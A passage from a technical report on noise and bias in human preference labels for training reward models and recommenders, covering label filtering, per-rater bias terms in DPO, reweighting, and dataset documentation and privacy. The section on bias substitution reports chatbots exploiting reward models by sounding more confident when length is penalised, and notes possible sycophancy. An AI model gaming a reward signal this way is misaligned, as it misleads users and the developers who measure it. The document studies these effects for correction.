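The software searches for the matches with the lowest total penalty, but it only has to match a fixed share of the data. It leaves out the labels with the highest penalties, trains the reward model on the rest, and repeats the process as the predictions change. The best share to keep is roughly one minus the noise rate, so a developer who expects 20% of labels to be wrong would keep 80%.

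Pan and colleagues tested this by flipping training labels in three datasets. They left the test labels unchanged and measured the squared error of the predictions.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Adjusting predictions for estimated flip rates | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Best competing method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
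| *SelectiveRM* | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

*SelectiveRM* cut the error by 11% to 36% compared with ordinary training, but by only 1% to 8% compared with the best competing method. When the researchers ignored the meaning of the texts and only dropped labels far from the predictions, the error on HelpSteer was 0.065, so most of the gain on that dataset did not require comparing similar texts.

Because the researchers had created the errors, they could treat every unflipped label as correct. In real data, a label may clash with those on similar answers because the rater wanted something unusual. Suppose 100 raters judge similar answers, and 70 favour jargon while 30 don't. If the method drops 20 of the 30 dissenting labels, the share favouring jargon rises from 70% to 87.5%. This does harm if the 30 have different tastes, and more harm if they are right and the majority has mistaken jargon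 for expertise. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fail when errors look like a consistent pattern, but they didn't test its effect on minority preferences.

A developer who uses a filter like this should keep the dropped labels and ask some of the same raters to judge those pairs again. If they mostly repeat their choices, the filter is removing opinions along with mistakes.

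### A bias parameter for each rater

To remove a shared bias, a developer has to specify what the labels are biased towards. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it since training began.

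Their method adds one number for each rater, θ, which measures how strongly that rater favours a declared feature, such as length:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + θ × (dA − dB))))

Here d is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If both answers are long or both are short, the bias term disappears and the label counts as usual.

When only one answer is long, the label's effect depends on whether the choice fits the rater's bias. If the two answers have equal scores, an ordinary label would push the gap between them by 0.5, whichever answer won. If the rater has a θ of 1, a vote for the long answer pushes the gap by only 0.27, because the bias already explains much of that vote, while a vote for the short answer pushes it by 0.73.

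The software estimates the raters' biases while it trains the chatbot. But Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can determine only the differences between these biases, not their average. In the table below, two raters compare a long answer with a short one that is otherwise equally good.

| Value of length in itself | Ann's bias | Bob's bias | Chance that Ann picks the long answer | Chance that Bob does |
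|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 71% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 71% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 | 71% | 57% |

The votes would be the same whether both raters overrate length, only Ann does, or Ann is right and Bob underrates it. In each case, Ann's bias is 0.6 higher than Bob's. More votes would make the 71% and 57% more precise but wouldn't show which case is true, so someone has to decide how much length ought to count.

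Even differences in bias between raters can be measured only if the raters overlap. Two raters must have judged the same pair, in which only one item has the feature, or be linked through other raters who share such pairs with them. If a company gives one set of pairs to its French office and another to its Danish office, it can't tell from the votes which office is more biased.

By default, the method keeps the feature as common as it was in the original chatbot's answers. This is convenient, but the original chatbot may already be too wordy. The developer can instead set a target, such as using women's and men's names equally often. Length has no obvious target, because some questions need long answers.

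The idea also applies to recommenders. Ferrara, Bonchi and other colleagues had already used the same bias term in a 2024 model for ranking items from comparisons. For example, Tournesol could estimate how strongly each contributor favours long videos, but its team would still have to decide whether long videos should keep that advantage.

### Planted biases and real raters

Ferrara and colleagues first tested *BA-DPO* on biases they had created. They signed each answer in about 7,200 pairs with a first name associated with women or men and with black or white Americans. Sixty simulated raters then voted, with an average bias of about 1 towards women's names and towards names associated with black people. The original chatbots used each kind of name about half the time.

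| Model and type of name | Original chatbot | Ordinary DPO | *BA-DPO* | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, women's names | 50% | 96% | 55% | 89% |
| Small model, black-associated names | 52% | 99% | 61% | 81% |
| Larger model, women's names | 47% | 97% | 49% | 95% |
| Larger model, black-associated names | 52% | 99% | 56% | 93% |

These figures come from a simple version with one shared bias parameter per feature. Giving each rater their own deviation from the average changed the chatbot very little. The theory predicts this, because the chatbot is not given the rater's identity and so can learn only the bias that raters share. A developer without rater codes can therefore still use the method. The individual estimates are useful for checking raters, and their correlations with the planted biases were 0.95 and 0.98.

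The simulated raters voted according to the same formula that the method then fitted, so the results are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. But real raters may not favour a feature by the same amount in every pair.

The second test used 30,847 real judgements from 227 raters in MultiPref. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Ordinary DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words) and the larger model's from 310 to 378. *BA-DPO* removed 45% to 51% of the increase.

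It isn't clear that removing half is the right amount. Ferrara and colleagues compared how accurately each trained model predicted new labels for pairs that differed in length and for pairs that didn't. With ordinary DPO, the small model was 13 percentage points more accurate when length differed, which suggests that it relied on length. *BA-DPO* cut this advantage to between 0 and 2 points. However, zero is the right goal only if the two kinds of pairs are otherwise equally easy to judge.

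R-DPO, a method that penalises length directly, removed 77% to 89% of the increase, but its models predicted labels less well when the two answers differed in length. When Ferrara and colleagues used R-DPO's published penalty strength on the small model, answers shrank to 138 tokens. The share of answers with formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

### When one bias replaces another

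Length, formatting and confidence often occur together in answers, so a model that can no longer earn reward through one may rely more on the others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training small chatbots with a public reward model and subtracting points for every token a chatbot wrote. They trained four chatbots at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

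| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the chatbot also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is strong evidence that the penalty caused both changes.

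One likely reason is that a chatbot can shorten its answers by leaving out expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to score confident-sounding answers higher. This explains the rise in confidence better than the drop in accuracy. A chatbot with fewer words to work out an answer might make more mistakes even if its tone stayed the same.

Penalising length might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy.

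Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reliably detect this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases in which the reward models, the correction and all the test results are identical, and only the starting chatbot differs. After training, one chatbot has lost the bias cleanly, another has improved but picked up a different bias, a third has exchanged one bias for another without improving, and the fourth has become worse. Adding the true quality of every answer to the test wouldn't distinguish the cases, because training leads each chatbot to write different answers from those in the test.

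To test a correction, the developer should train a chatbot with the corrected reward model, or at least use that model to select answers, and then measure the answers' confidence, length and sycophancy as well as their quality. The test should use more than one starting chatbot. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Unlike most such work, *BA-DPO* tests answers from the trained chatbots, but its main measures don't include confidence or sycophancy.

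### Using a small set of trusted labels

A developer who doesn't know which features cause a bias may still be able to measure its overall effect with a small set of better labels. Suppose an AI model labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 60% of them. People also label 500 of these pairs and pick the longer answer in 54% of them, while the AI picks it in 62% of the same 500. Subtracting this 8-point difference from the AI's 60% gives a corrected figure of 52% for all 10,000 pairs. This is lower than the people's 54% because, judging by the AI's labels, the 500 pairs favoured longer answers slightly more than the rest did.

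With only a few human labels, the 8-point correction could itself be mostly chance. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of it. In their idealised formula,

share of the bias to remove = bias² / (bias² + sampling variance of the correction)

The method removes 80% of the bias when the bias is twice as large as the typical sampling error, but only 20% when it is half as large as that error, because a full correction would then add more error than it removed. The software estimates these quantities and adjusts the correction during training.

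Frankel and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier methods of this kind when trusted labels were scarce. Their largest test with preference labels used UltraFeedback, whose original labels come from an AI model, so it provides limited evidence about how closely the method would match people's judgments.

The same approach could correct crowdworkers' labels with specialists' labels, or watch time with survey answers. Trusted labels could also determine the average that *BA-DPO* can't. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using raters known to be unbiased, but choosing them again requires deciding how much length should count. If the specialists share the crowdworkers' taste for long answers, the correction won't remove it.

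### Limiting each contributor's influence

Anyone can open an account on Tournesol, so its scoring software has to work even when some contributors are dishonest. The software uses a variant of the median and also limits how far one person can move a video's score. In the system Hoang and colleagues describe, a contributor with one full vote can shift the combined score by at most 0.1 before the software compresses it into the range from −100 to 100. On the public scale, this limit is about 10 points for a video near zero and less than 1 point for a video near 90.

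A video that nobody has compared starts at zero, so it needs at least ten full votes to reach 71, however good it is. This rule stops one person from promoting a bad video, but it also keeps the scores of good videos low until more people find them.

The trust that a person can pass on by vouching is also limited. Someone with a trusted email address starts with 0.8 of a vote. Vouching for one newcomer without such an address guarantees that newcomer about 0.11 of a vote, while vouching for ten gives each about 0.04. Hoang and colleagues prove that a contributor's vouches can add at most four times that contributor's own trust to the combined trust of everyone else, even through long chains of accounts. A dishonest member with a trust of 0.8 could therefore create at most 3.2 votes' worth of trust for fake accounts.

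Private comparisons count for half as much as public ones, because outsiders can't check them for manipulation. This introduces bias, because people who fear trouble from a government or an employer are more likely to keep their judgements private. The rule therefore halves their influence on the videos that are most dangerous to speak about openly.

None of these limits corrects an error that most contributors share. If nearly everyone overrates charming presenters by 0.5, the median will also be about 0.5 too high.

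### Reweighting by population

If contributors differ from the population a recommender serves, the platform can give more weight to underrepresented groups. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the contributors. Suppose women are half of the population but only 200 of 1,000 contributors. Each woman gets a weight of 2.5 and each man 0.625. If a video's average score is 1 among women and 0 among men, reweighting raises its overall average from 0.2 to 0.5.

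The new average is less precise because it depends heavily on 200 people. The 1,000 contributors now provide about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. A developer can reweight a reward model's data in the same way by multiplying the loss on each label by the rater's weight.

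Researchers often reweight on several traits at once. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) reweighted a sample of X (formerly Twitter) users, adjusting the weights repeatedly until traits such as age, education and political leaning matched survey figures for the site. This matches the total for each trait, but not necessarily the totals for combinations of traits, such as older women without a degree. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) instead estimated how likely each kind of person was to be in its sample and gave more weight to the less likely kinds.

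Another option is to use only a balanced subset of the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes the Community Alignment dataset, reports that 69% of the raters in India were men. In a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, the figure was 54%. Balancing is easy to understand and avoids extreme weights, but it leaves some labels unused.

All of these methods assume that the people who took part resemble those in their group who didn't. Weights can't represent a group with no members in the sample.

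Demographic weights also cannot replace the missing critics of specialist videos. If only fans of mathematics compare mathematics videos, the platform can weight their answers to match the population's ages and sexes exactly, but all the answers will still come from fans. Nor can any set of weights remove a bias found in every group, such as a preference for confident answers.

Reweighting also conflicts with Tournesol's limits on each contributor's influence. If people over 70 are 1% of contributors and 10% of the population, each would get ten times the usual weight. Anyone who falsely claimed to be over 70 could get that weight, so a platform would have to verify ages or cap the weights and accept that some imbalance will remain.

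## How to document the limits of a preference dataset

Nearly every correction for noise or bias depends on something the dataset's creators recorded. Later users can't give more weight to an underrepresented age group if nobody asked contributors their age, and they can't estimate each rater's reliability if the files contain no rater IDs. Good documentation lists the errors that users can measure or correct and the uses they should avoid.

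### Documentation schemes

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known scheme, *Datasheets for Datasets*, in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves. A dataset's creators answer a list of questions about it, from why they made it to who will maintain it. Several are directly about labels, such as whether the data contain errors or noise, how much crowdworkers earned, and whether the creators kept the raw data.

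*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman (2018), asks dataset creators to describe the people who wrote or spoke the text separately from the people who annotated it. *CrowdWorkSheets*, by Mark Díaz and colleagues (2022), comes closest to what preference labels need, because it covers subjective tasks and how individual answers become final labels. *Data Cards*, by Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google (2022), arranges the information in layers, so a reader can start with a summary and go deeper.

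Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Its responsible AI extension has fields for details such as annotator demographics and known biases.

| Scheme | Most useful part for preference labels | What a creator could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Errors, pay, raw data and unsuitable uses | How often raters repeat their choices |
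| *Data Statements* | Who the annotators were | Agreement, ties and how pairs were chosen |
| *CrowdWorkSheets* | Disagreement, and how individual answers became labels | Item order and repeat judgements |
| *Data Cards* | Short summary with detail underneath | Anything specific to pairs |
| Croissant's responsible-AI fields | Annotations per item and annotator demographics, readable by software | The measured size of a bias |

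These schemes are meant for all kinds of datasets, in most of which a label belongs to a single item, whereas a preference label belongs to a pair. Documentation for a preference dataset should therefore cover who picked the pairs, which item came first, whether raters could declare a tie, and whether enough pairs share items to put every item on one scale. All of this fits under the existing headings, but a dataset's creator can complete the form without mentioning any of it.

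Making the form compulsory helps only partly. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required a Croissant file with submissions to its 2025 datasets track. Software can check that the file exists and has the right structure, but the field for biases takes free text, so "raters may favour longer answers" passes the check as easily as a measured effect.

Recent legal requirements are even less specific. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models. The template applies to preference data, because it covers every stage of training, including alignment. But it organises the data mainly by source, such as public datasets, web pages and user data, and doesn't require providers to report what question raters answered or how often they agreed. California's Assembly Bill 2013,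 in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data, including the types of labels, but a phrase such as "human preference comparisons" would arguably meet the requirement on labels.

### What six datasets publish

The table compares the public files and papers of six datasets. Five have already appeared in this report, and the sixth, HelpSteer3, is NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer2.

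| | HH-RLHF | MultiPref | HelpSteer3 | PRISM | compar:IA | Tournesol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What raters judged | The more helpful and honest reply, or the more harmful one | The better answer overall and on three criteria | The better answer, in seven grades | Each reply, from 1 to 100 | The answer they preferred | Which video "should be largely recommended", plus nine optional criteria |
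| Rater code | None | Yes | None | Yes | Short-term session at most | Public username |
| Judgements per pair | One | Four | Up to three | One person's scores | One | One per contributor |
| Ties | None | Yes | Yes | Equal scores | Yes | Middle of the slider |
| Item order | Lost | Answers A and B | Answers 1 and 2 | Replies numbered in each turn | Models A and B | Videos A and B |
| Time | None | Time spent and date | None | Length of conversation | Date of vote | Week of comparison |
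| Rater's background | None in the files | Level of expertise | None per rater | Detailed survey | Not collected | Optional, public or private (2021) |

None of the six datasets includes the rater's device type. They also differ in what they exclude. HH-RLHF omits the weakest preferences, HelpSteer3 drops outlying judgements, compar:IA removes conversations that seem to contain personal information, and Tournesol withholds any comparison involving a privately rated video.

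HH-RLHF shows why the exact question matters. Bai and colleagues write that for the most part they "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", so the labels may not reflect a shared definition of "helpful". The two halves of the dataset also recorded opposite choices. Crowdworkers picked the better reply at each step when asking for help, but the more harmful reply when trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anyone combining the raw choices would have to reverse one set first. The helpful conversations also tend to improve over time while the harmful ones get worse, and Bai and colleagues warn that this may cause subtle problems in training.

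The files label each pair of replies "chosen" and "rejected" but don't record the order in which they appeared. If crowdworkers favoured the reply on the left, nobody can measure that bias from the public data. Shetty's file of YouTube comedy votes keeps the left and right positions but doesn't identify the voter. The labels A and B record the display order only if the software never reshuffled the items, so the documentation should say whether it did.

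Dropping ties can also change the results. MultiPref has 41,844 judgements, and Ferrara and colleagues had 30,847 left after removing ties, so raters called a tie about 26% of the time. Suppose 50 of 100 raters choose A, 24 choose B and 26 call a tie. Without the ties, A wins 68% of the votes, a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.73. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, A's share is 63% and the gap is 0.53. Someone who received only the 74 decisive votes could not calculate the smaller gap.

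Ferrara and colleagues call MultiPref one of the few public preference datasets that identify annotators by code. Other researchers have used those codes in ways the dataset's creators may not have planned. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests how well ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness account for a rater's overall choice, using either the rater's own ratings or the average of the other three raters'. The researchers also used dates to divide earlier judgements from later ones. Their analysis required separate labels and rater codes, so it would be impossible with HH-RLHF.

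Some published preferences are calculated from ratings of individual answers. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other, treating a difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. This is reasonable, but a rater who gave both answers a 4 might still have preferred one if asked to choose. Documentation should identify preferences calculated this way.

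Growing datasets also need a date and version number. Tournesol had about 137,000 comparisons in August 2023. *Solidago* (2022, later updated), a paper on Tournesol's scoring software, reports over 190,000 comparisons from more than 10,000 users. Researchers can't reproduce a result from "the Tournesol dataset" without knowing which version the original researchers downloaded and whether their count included private comparisons.

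### What to report

The following list adds to a general datasheet what matters most for comparisons.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Target and wording | What the labels should measure, the exact question and instructions, and the date of every change |
| Recruitment and pay | Where raters came from, how they qualified, what they earned, and how many labels the typical and the most active rater gave |
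| Choice of pairs | Who or what chose them, how many comparisons each item has, and whether shared items connect them all |
| Agreement and repeats | Both rates, how ties count, the number of pairs and raters, and the time between repeats |
| Known biases | The size of each effect, its uncertainty and the test that measured it |
| Missing records | Which fields are missing, for what share of labels, and for which kinds of rater |
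| Filtering | Each rule, how many labels it removed, and whether the originals survive |
| Unsuitable uses | Each use, with the reason |

*Community Alignment*, the five-country dataset, is a good model for the first two items. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports 3,603 annotators with a median of 26 conversations and 67 comparisons each, and a maximum of 249 conversations for one person. These figures show that no individual dominates, which an average alone would not show. The paper also explains that annotators judged by their own opinion instead of an outside standard, so low agreement in that dataset is not evidence of carelessness.

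A plot or a few counts are enough to document which pairs were compared. Hoang and colleagues drew Tournesol's 2021 videos as a network, with a line between any two that someone had compared. The network had a dense centre, but many videos were only weakly linked to the rest. Scores for videos at the edge depend on a few comparisons, so a single misclick can shift the scores of a whole group.

Agreement and repeat rates mean little without sample sizes. If raters repeat 80% of their choices, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 independent repeats and 3.5 with 500. The pairs should be a random sample, because a repeat rate measured only on easy pairs will overstate how consistent the raters are.

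Dataset documentation needs to give the filtering removal rate for each topic, because filters rarely affect all topics equally. Suppose a privacy filter removes 5% of all conversations but 20% of those about health. If health made up 4% of the original conversations, its share would fall to 3.4% in the release. Readers who saw only the overall 5% would not know that the filter removed health conversations at a higher rate.

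Documentation should distinguish legal limits on a dataset's use from requests and warnings about unsuitable uses. Termignon and colleagues explain that compar:IA's users may analyse the answers of proprietary models but not train on them, which is a legal limit. Hoang and colleagues asked people not to use Tournesol's data to target advertisements, but this request relied on goodwill because the licence they named in 2021, CC BY-SA, allows commercial use.

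### From a vague caveat to a testable one

Termignon and colleagues are unusually frank about compar:IA's weaknesses, but in most of their caveats they write only that something "may" affect the votes, so a reader can't tell whether the effect is large, small or absent. A caveat is testable if it specifies which votes it applies to and includes a prediction that could turn out false.

| Caveat about compar:IA | Testable version |
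|---|---|
| Some visitors may not read both answers | Very fast votes go to the longer answer more often than slower votes on similar pairs |
| Open models may have suffered from running without system prompts | The same open models win more often against the same commercial models after the policy changed |
| A model's speed may influence votes | A model wins less often when the site delays its answer by a random amount |
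| The site's publicity may encourage questions about French culture | Such questions are more common on the site than in French speakers' everyday chatbot use |

The first might work as follows, with invented figures. An analyst defines a fast vote as one that implies reading at over 1,000 words a minute, then selects pairs in which one answer is about twice as long as the other. The longer answer wins 60% of 2,000 fast votes and 54% of 20,000 slower ones. The analyst can then document that 9% of votes on such pairs are fast, and that these favour the longer answer by 6 percentage points more than the rest, with a margin of error of about 2 points. A later user can remove the fast votes and see whether the ranking of models changes.

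If both rates had been 54%, some visitors might still be skimming, but the votes would not be evidence that skimming favours length. The documentation should report such a null result too. An analyst who tests twenty unrelated biases at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one that isn't there, so a list of only the positive findings would mislead readers.

Some caveats can't be tested with the published data. The companies that run open models for compar:IA sometimes use compressed versions without saying so, and Termignon and colleagues can't always check. The documentation should then say which record would settle the question and why nobody has it.

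### A specimen statement

The following statement describes an invented dataset. The library network, the volunteers and all the figures are fictional.

> Northshore Video Comparisons, version 2.1 (an invented example), contains 48,200 comparisons of 6,100 educational videos, made by 2,310 volunteers up to 30 June 2026. We asked, "Which of these videos should the library recommend to more adult visitors?" Volunteers could answer left, right or about equal, and we kept the 9,158 "about equal" answers (19%). We recruited through newsletters and posters in 14 libraries and paid nobody. The median volunteer made 6 comparisons, while the most active 23 people made 31% of them all. Of the 41% who answered our optional survey, just over half were older than 60. Volunteers chose 80% of the pairs themselves, and our software chose the rest at random from videos the volunteer had watched. We checked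 consistency on pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset. A second volunteer agreed with the first on 68% of 1,000 pairs (95% interval 65% to 71%), and volunteers repeated their own choice on 81% of 340 pairs after two to four weeks (77% to 85%). Both figures leave out ties, and the intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat every answer as independent. We randomised left and right, and the left video won 51.2% of 39,042 decisive votes (50.7% to 51.7%). In a separate test with 600 votes, well-known channels won 63% of the time with their names showing and 57% with the names hidden. The true effect of the name could be anywhere from a 2-point loss to a 14-point gain. We have no viewing history for 38% of comparisons, no response times before March 2025 and no record of the device. We removed 1,130 comparisons from 41 accounts that appeared to be duplicates, and we keep the originals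 for researchers who apply. These labels are unsuitable for judging whether a video is medically accurate, because we did not ask about accuracy, and they do not represent the views of people who don't use libraries. Scores for videos with fewer than five comparisons are too uncertain to rank.

These paragraphs show that volunteers agree with themselves 81% of the time but with each other only 68% of the time. Their preferences must therefore differ in some lasting way, and a recommender that gave everyone the same list would disappoint some of them. The position effect is real but tiny. The effect of famous channels is still uncertain, but the next team to use the data will know roughly how large a test would settle it.

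The statement also warns of missing critics, because most of the pairs come from videos that volunteers chose to watch.

### The UltraFeedback error

Even a good statement of limits describes only the problems its writers know about. Raw records let other people find problems the writers missed, as happened with UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of chatbot answers. Its labels came from GPT-4 rather than from people. GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer with an overall score, and also rated the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following.

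Developers found the error while preparing the data to train a chatbot called Notus. According to dvilasuero, who updated the chatbot's documentation on the sharing site Hugging Face, they sorted the examples to put the highest-scoring chosen answers first. Many of those answers looked poor and had highly negative critiques, yet their score was usually 10, the maximum. The developers reported the fault and soon narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples.

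UltraFeedback's maintainers later wrote that 2,628 answers in the first version had an overall score of 10, and that many of these should have been 1. To correct the scores, they averaged each answer's ratings on the criteria. They changed the overall score to 1 if the average was 2 or less, and kept the 10 if it was more than 4. They had the remaining answers scored again from the original critiques.

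Finding and fixing the error both depended on records that a file of only "chosen" and "rejected" answers would have left out. In such a file, a bad answer wrongly scored 10 would have looked like any other noisy label.

A new selection method, rather than the error, changed about half of the preferred answers. According to the Notus documentation, while the fault was being fixed, the Notus developers stopped using the overall score and instead chose the answer with the best average rating on the criteria. Wu's account suggests that the error caused these changes, but UltraFeedback has roughly 64,000 prompts, so the 2,000 faulty examples could affect at most about 3% of them.

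The change of scoring rule mattered far more than the bug, partly because many of the answers were close in quality. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected answers identical scores. When two answers are nearly tied, almost any change in the rule can reverse their order.

The criteria can also conflict. Suppose answer A gets 5 for helpfulness, 4 for honesty, 3 for truthfulness and 5 for following instructions, while B gets 4, 4, 5 and 3. A has the better average (4.25 against 4), but a developer who puts truthfulness first would choose B. *Helpful or Safe?* makes a similar point about the version of UltraFeedback that developers often use for training. That version reduces the four ratings to one verdict, so its users don't get to decide which criteria matter most. Users who have the original ratings can apply their own rule.

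Documentation should also state when a model such as GPT-4 produced the labels, and this statement should stay with the data when people copy or merge it. Otherwise, later users may mistake the model's tendencies for human preferences.

### Cost and boilerplate

Documenting these limits takes time, but some parts take little. At a minute each, 500 repeat judgements take a little over eight hours, and they would add 0.3% to a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. Logging item order takes almost no effort if the software does it from the start, but the order may be impossible to reconstruct later. Experiments such as hiding channel names take more work, because somebody has to design them and recruit enough people. A small volunteer project could skip these experiments and state which biases it has not measured.

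Documentation can also become boilerplate. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards, the descriptions that accompany datasets on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Creators wrote most about what the data contained and how the files were organised, and least about considerations for using the data, which is where biases and limitations belong.

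Well-funded teams probably write better cards and also build datasets that more people want, so the gap between popular and unused datasets doesn't prove that good cards attract users. A completed section may also be uninformative. For example, "Labels may contain noise and bias" is true of every preference dataset.

Asking for numbers makes empty answers harder to write. A form could require either an agreement rate with its sample size or the words "not measured". Creators could still choose a flattering sample, but they would have to describe it, and readers could object. The form would also let people compare datasets without reading long documents. The full record can go in a more detailed layer, as in a Data Card.

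### Protecting raters in released data

The most serious objection is that detailed records can expose the people who gave the labels, even after their names are removed. For its recommender contest, Netflix released ratings from about 480,000 subscribers, identified only by random numbers. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out a subscriber's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Someone could learn these ratings from a conversation or a public film site, and then read the rest of the subscriber's ratings.

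A long list of video comparisons could identify people in the same way. Tournesol's public file dates each comparison only to the week, but that is still more precise than the dates used in the Netflix attack. The file also lists contributors by username, so anyone who uses the same name elsewhere can be recognised without statistics. Contributors choose to make their comparisons public, but they may not foresee what a few years of them will reveal together.

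Creators can reduce the risk in several ways, but each makes the dataset less useful to later users. They can publish coarse time bands, such as a reading speed of 500 to 1,000 words a minute and the month of the vote, instead of exact times. These bands keep most of the information needed to filter out careless votes. But Narayanan and Shmatikov's result suggests that making dates less precise won't by itself protect someone with a long and unusual history.

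Changing each rater's code at intervals breaks up those histories, but it also limits research on individual raters. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* studied 80 raters who had each given at least 50 earlier judgements and 10 later ones. If MultiPref had issued new codes after every 50 judgements, no rater would have qualified.

Controlled access keeps full records available to people who agree to conditions. compar:IA publishes filtered data openly and requires an application to use the raw data for research. Its filter removes a whole conversation when it detects personal information, because Termignon and colleagues judged that masking individual words might miss some details or distort the meaning. They also provide a public form for reporting anything the filter missed. Access controls have to cover every copy of a dataset. Hugging Face users must request access to the filtered compar:IA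 datasets, and 778 had done so by February 2026. The same datasets are open to anyone on the French government's data site, so the request form helps to measure interest but doesn't restrict access.

Aggregate tables reveal the least about individuals, and they are enough to report agreement rates, position effects and reading speeds. They can still reveal a person's score when groups are small. If a platform publishes an average score of 3 from four people, and three of them have made their scores of 4 public, the fourth must have given 0. A minimum group size of about ten helps, provided that nobody can subtract one table from another to isolate a smaller group.

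The sensible default is to publish summaries and give only approved researchers access to individual records. However, this can make errors harder to find. The UltraFeedback error came to light because outsiders could browse the data freely. Open release is easier to justify for labels that came from a model or from test answers written for the purpose than for volunteers' viewing habits.

### Commercial secrecy

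Companies have further reasons to withhold records. A competitor could learn from their prompts, labelling instructions or choice of vendors. Publishing the pairs with known answers would help careless raters pass quality checks.

A company can still publish results without releasing any prompts. For example, it can report that two raters agreed on 71% of 2,000 random pairs, that raters repeated 79% of their choices, and that padding an answer raised its win rate by 4 points. It can also report the number of test questions and raters' accuracy on them while keeping the questions secret.

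Agreement rates reported for a secret dataset are hard to trust, because a company could report only its best batch of labels. An outside auditor could draw the sample, have raters bound by confidentiality judge it again, and publish only the rates. This would cost more than a dataset card, but a few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a large discrepancy. With 400 pairs, a true agreement rate of 60% would almost never produce a measured rate of 71%.
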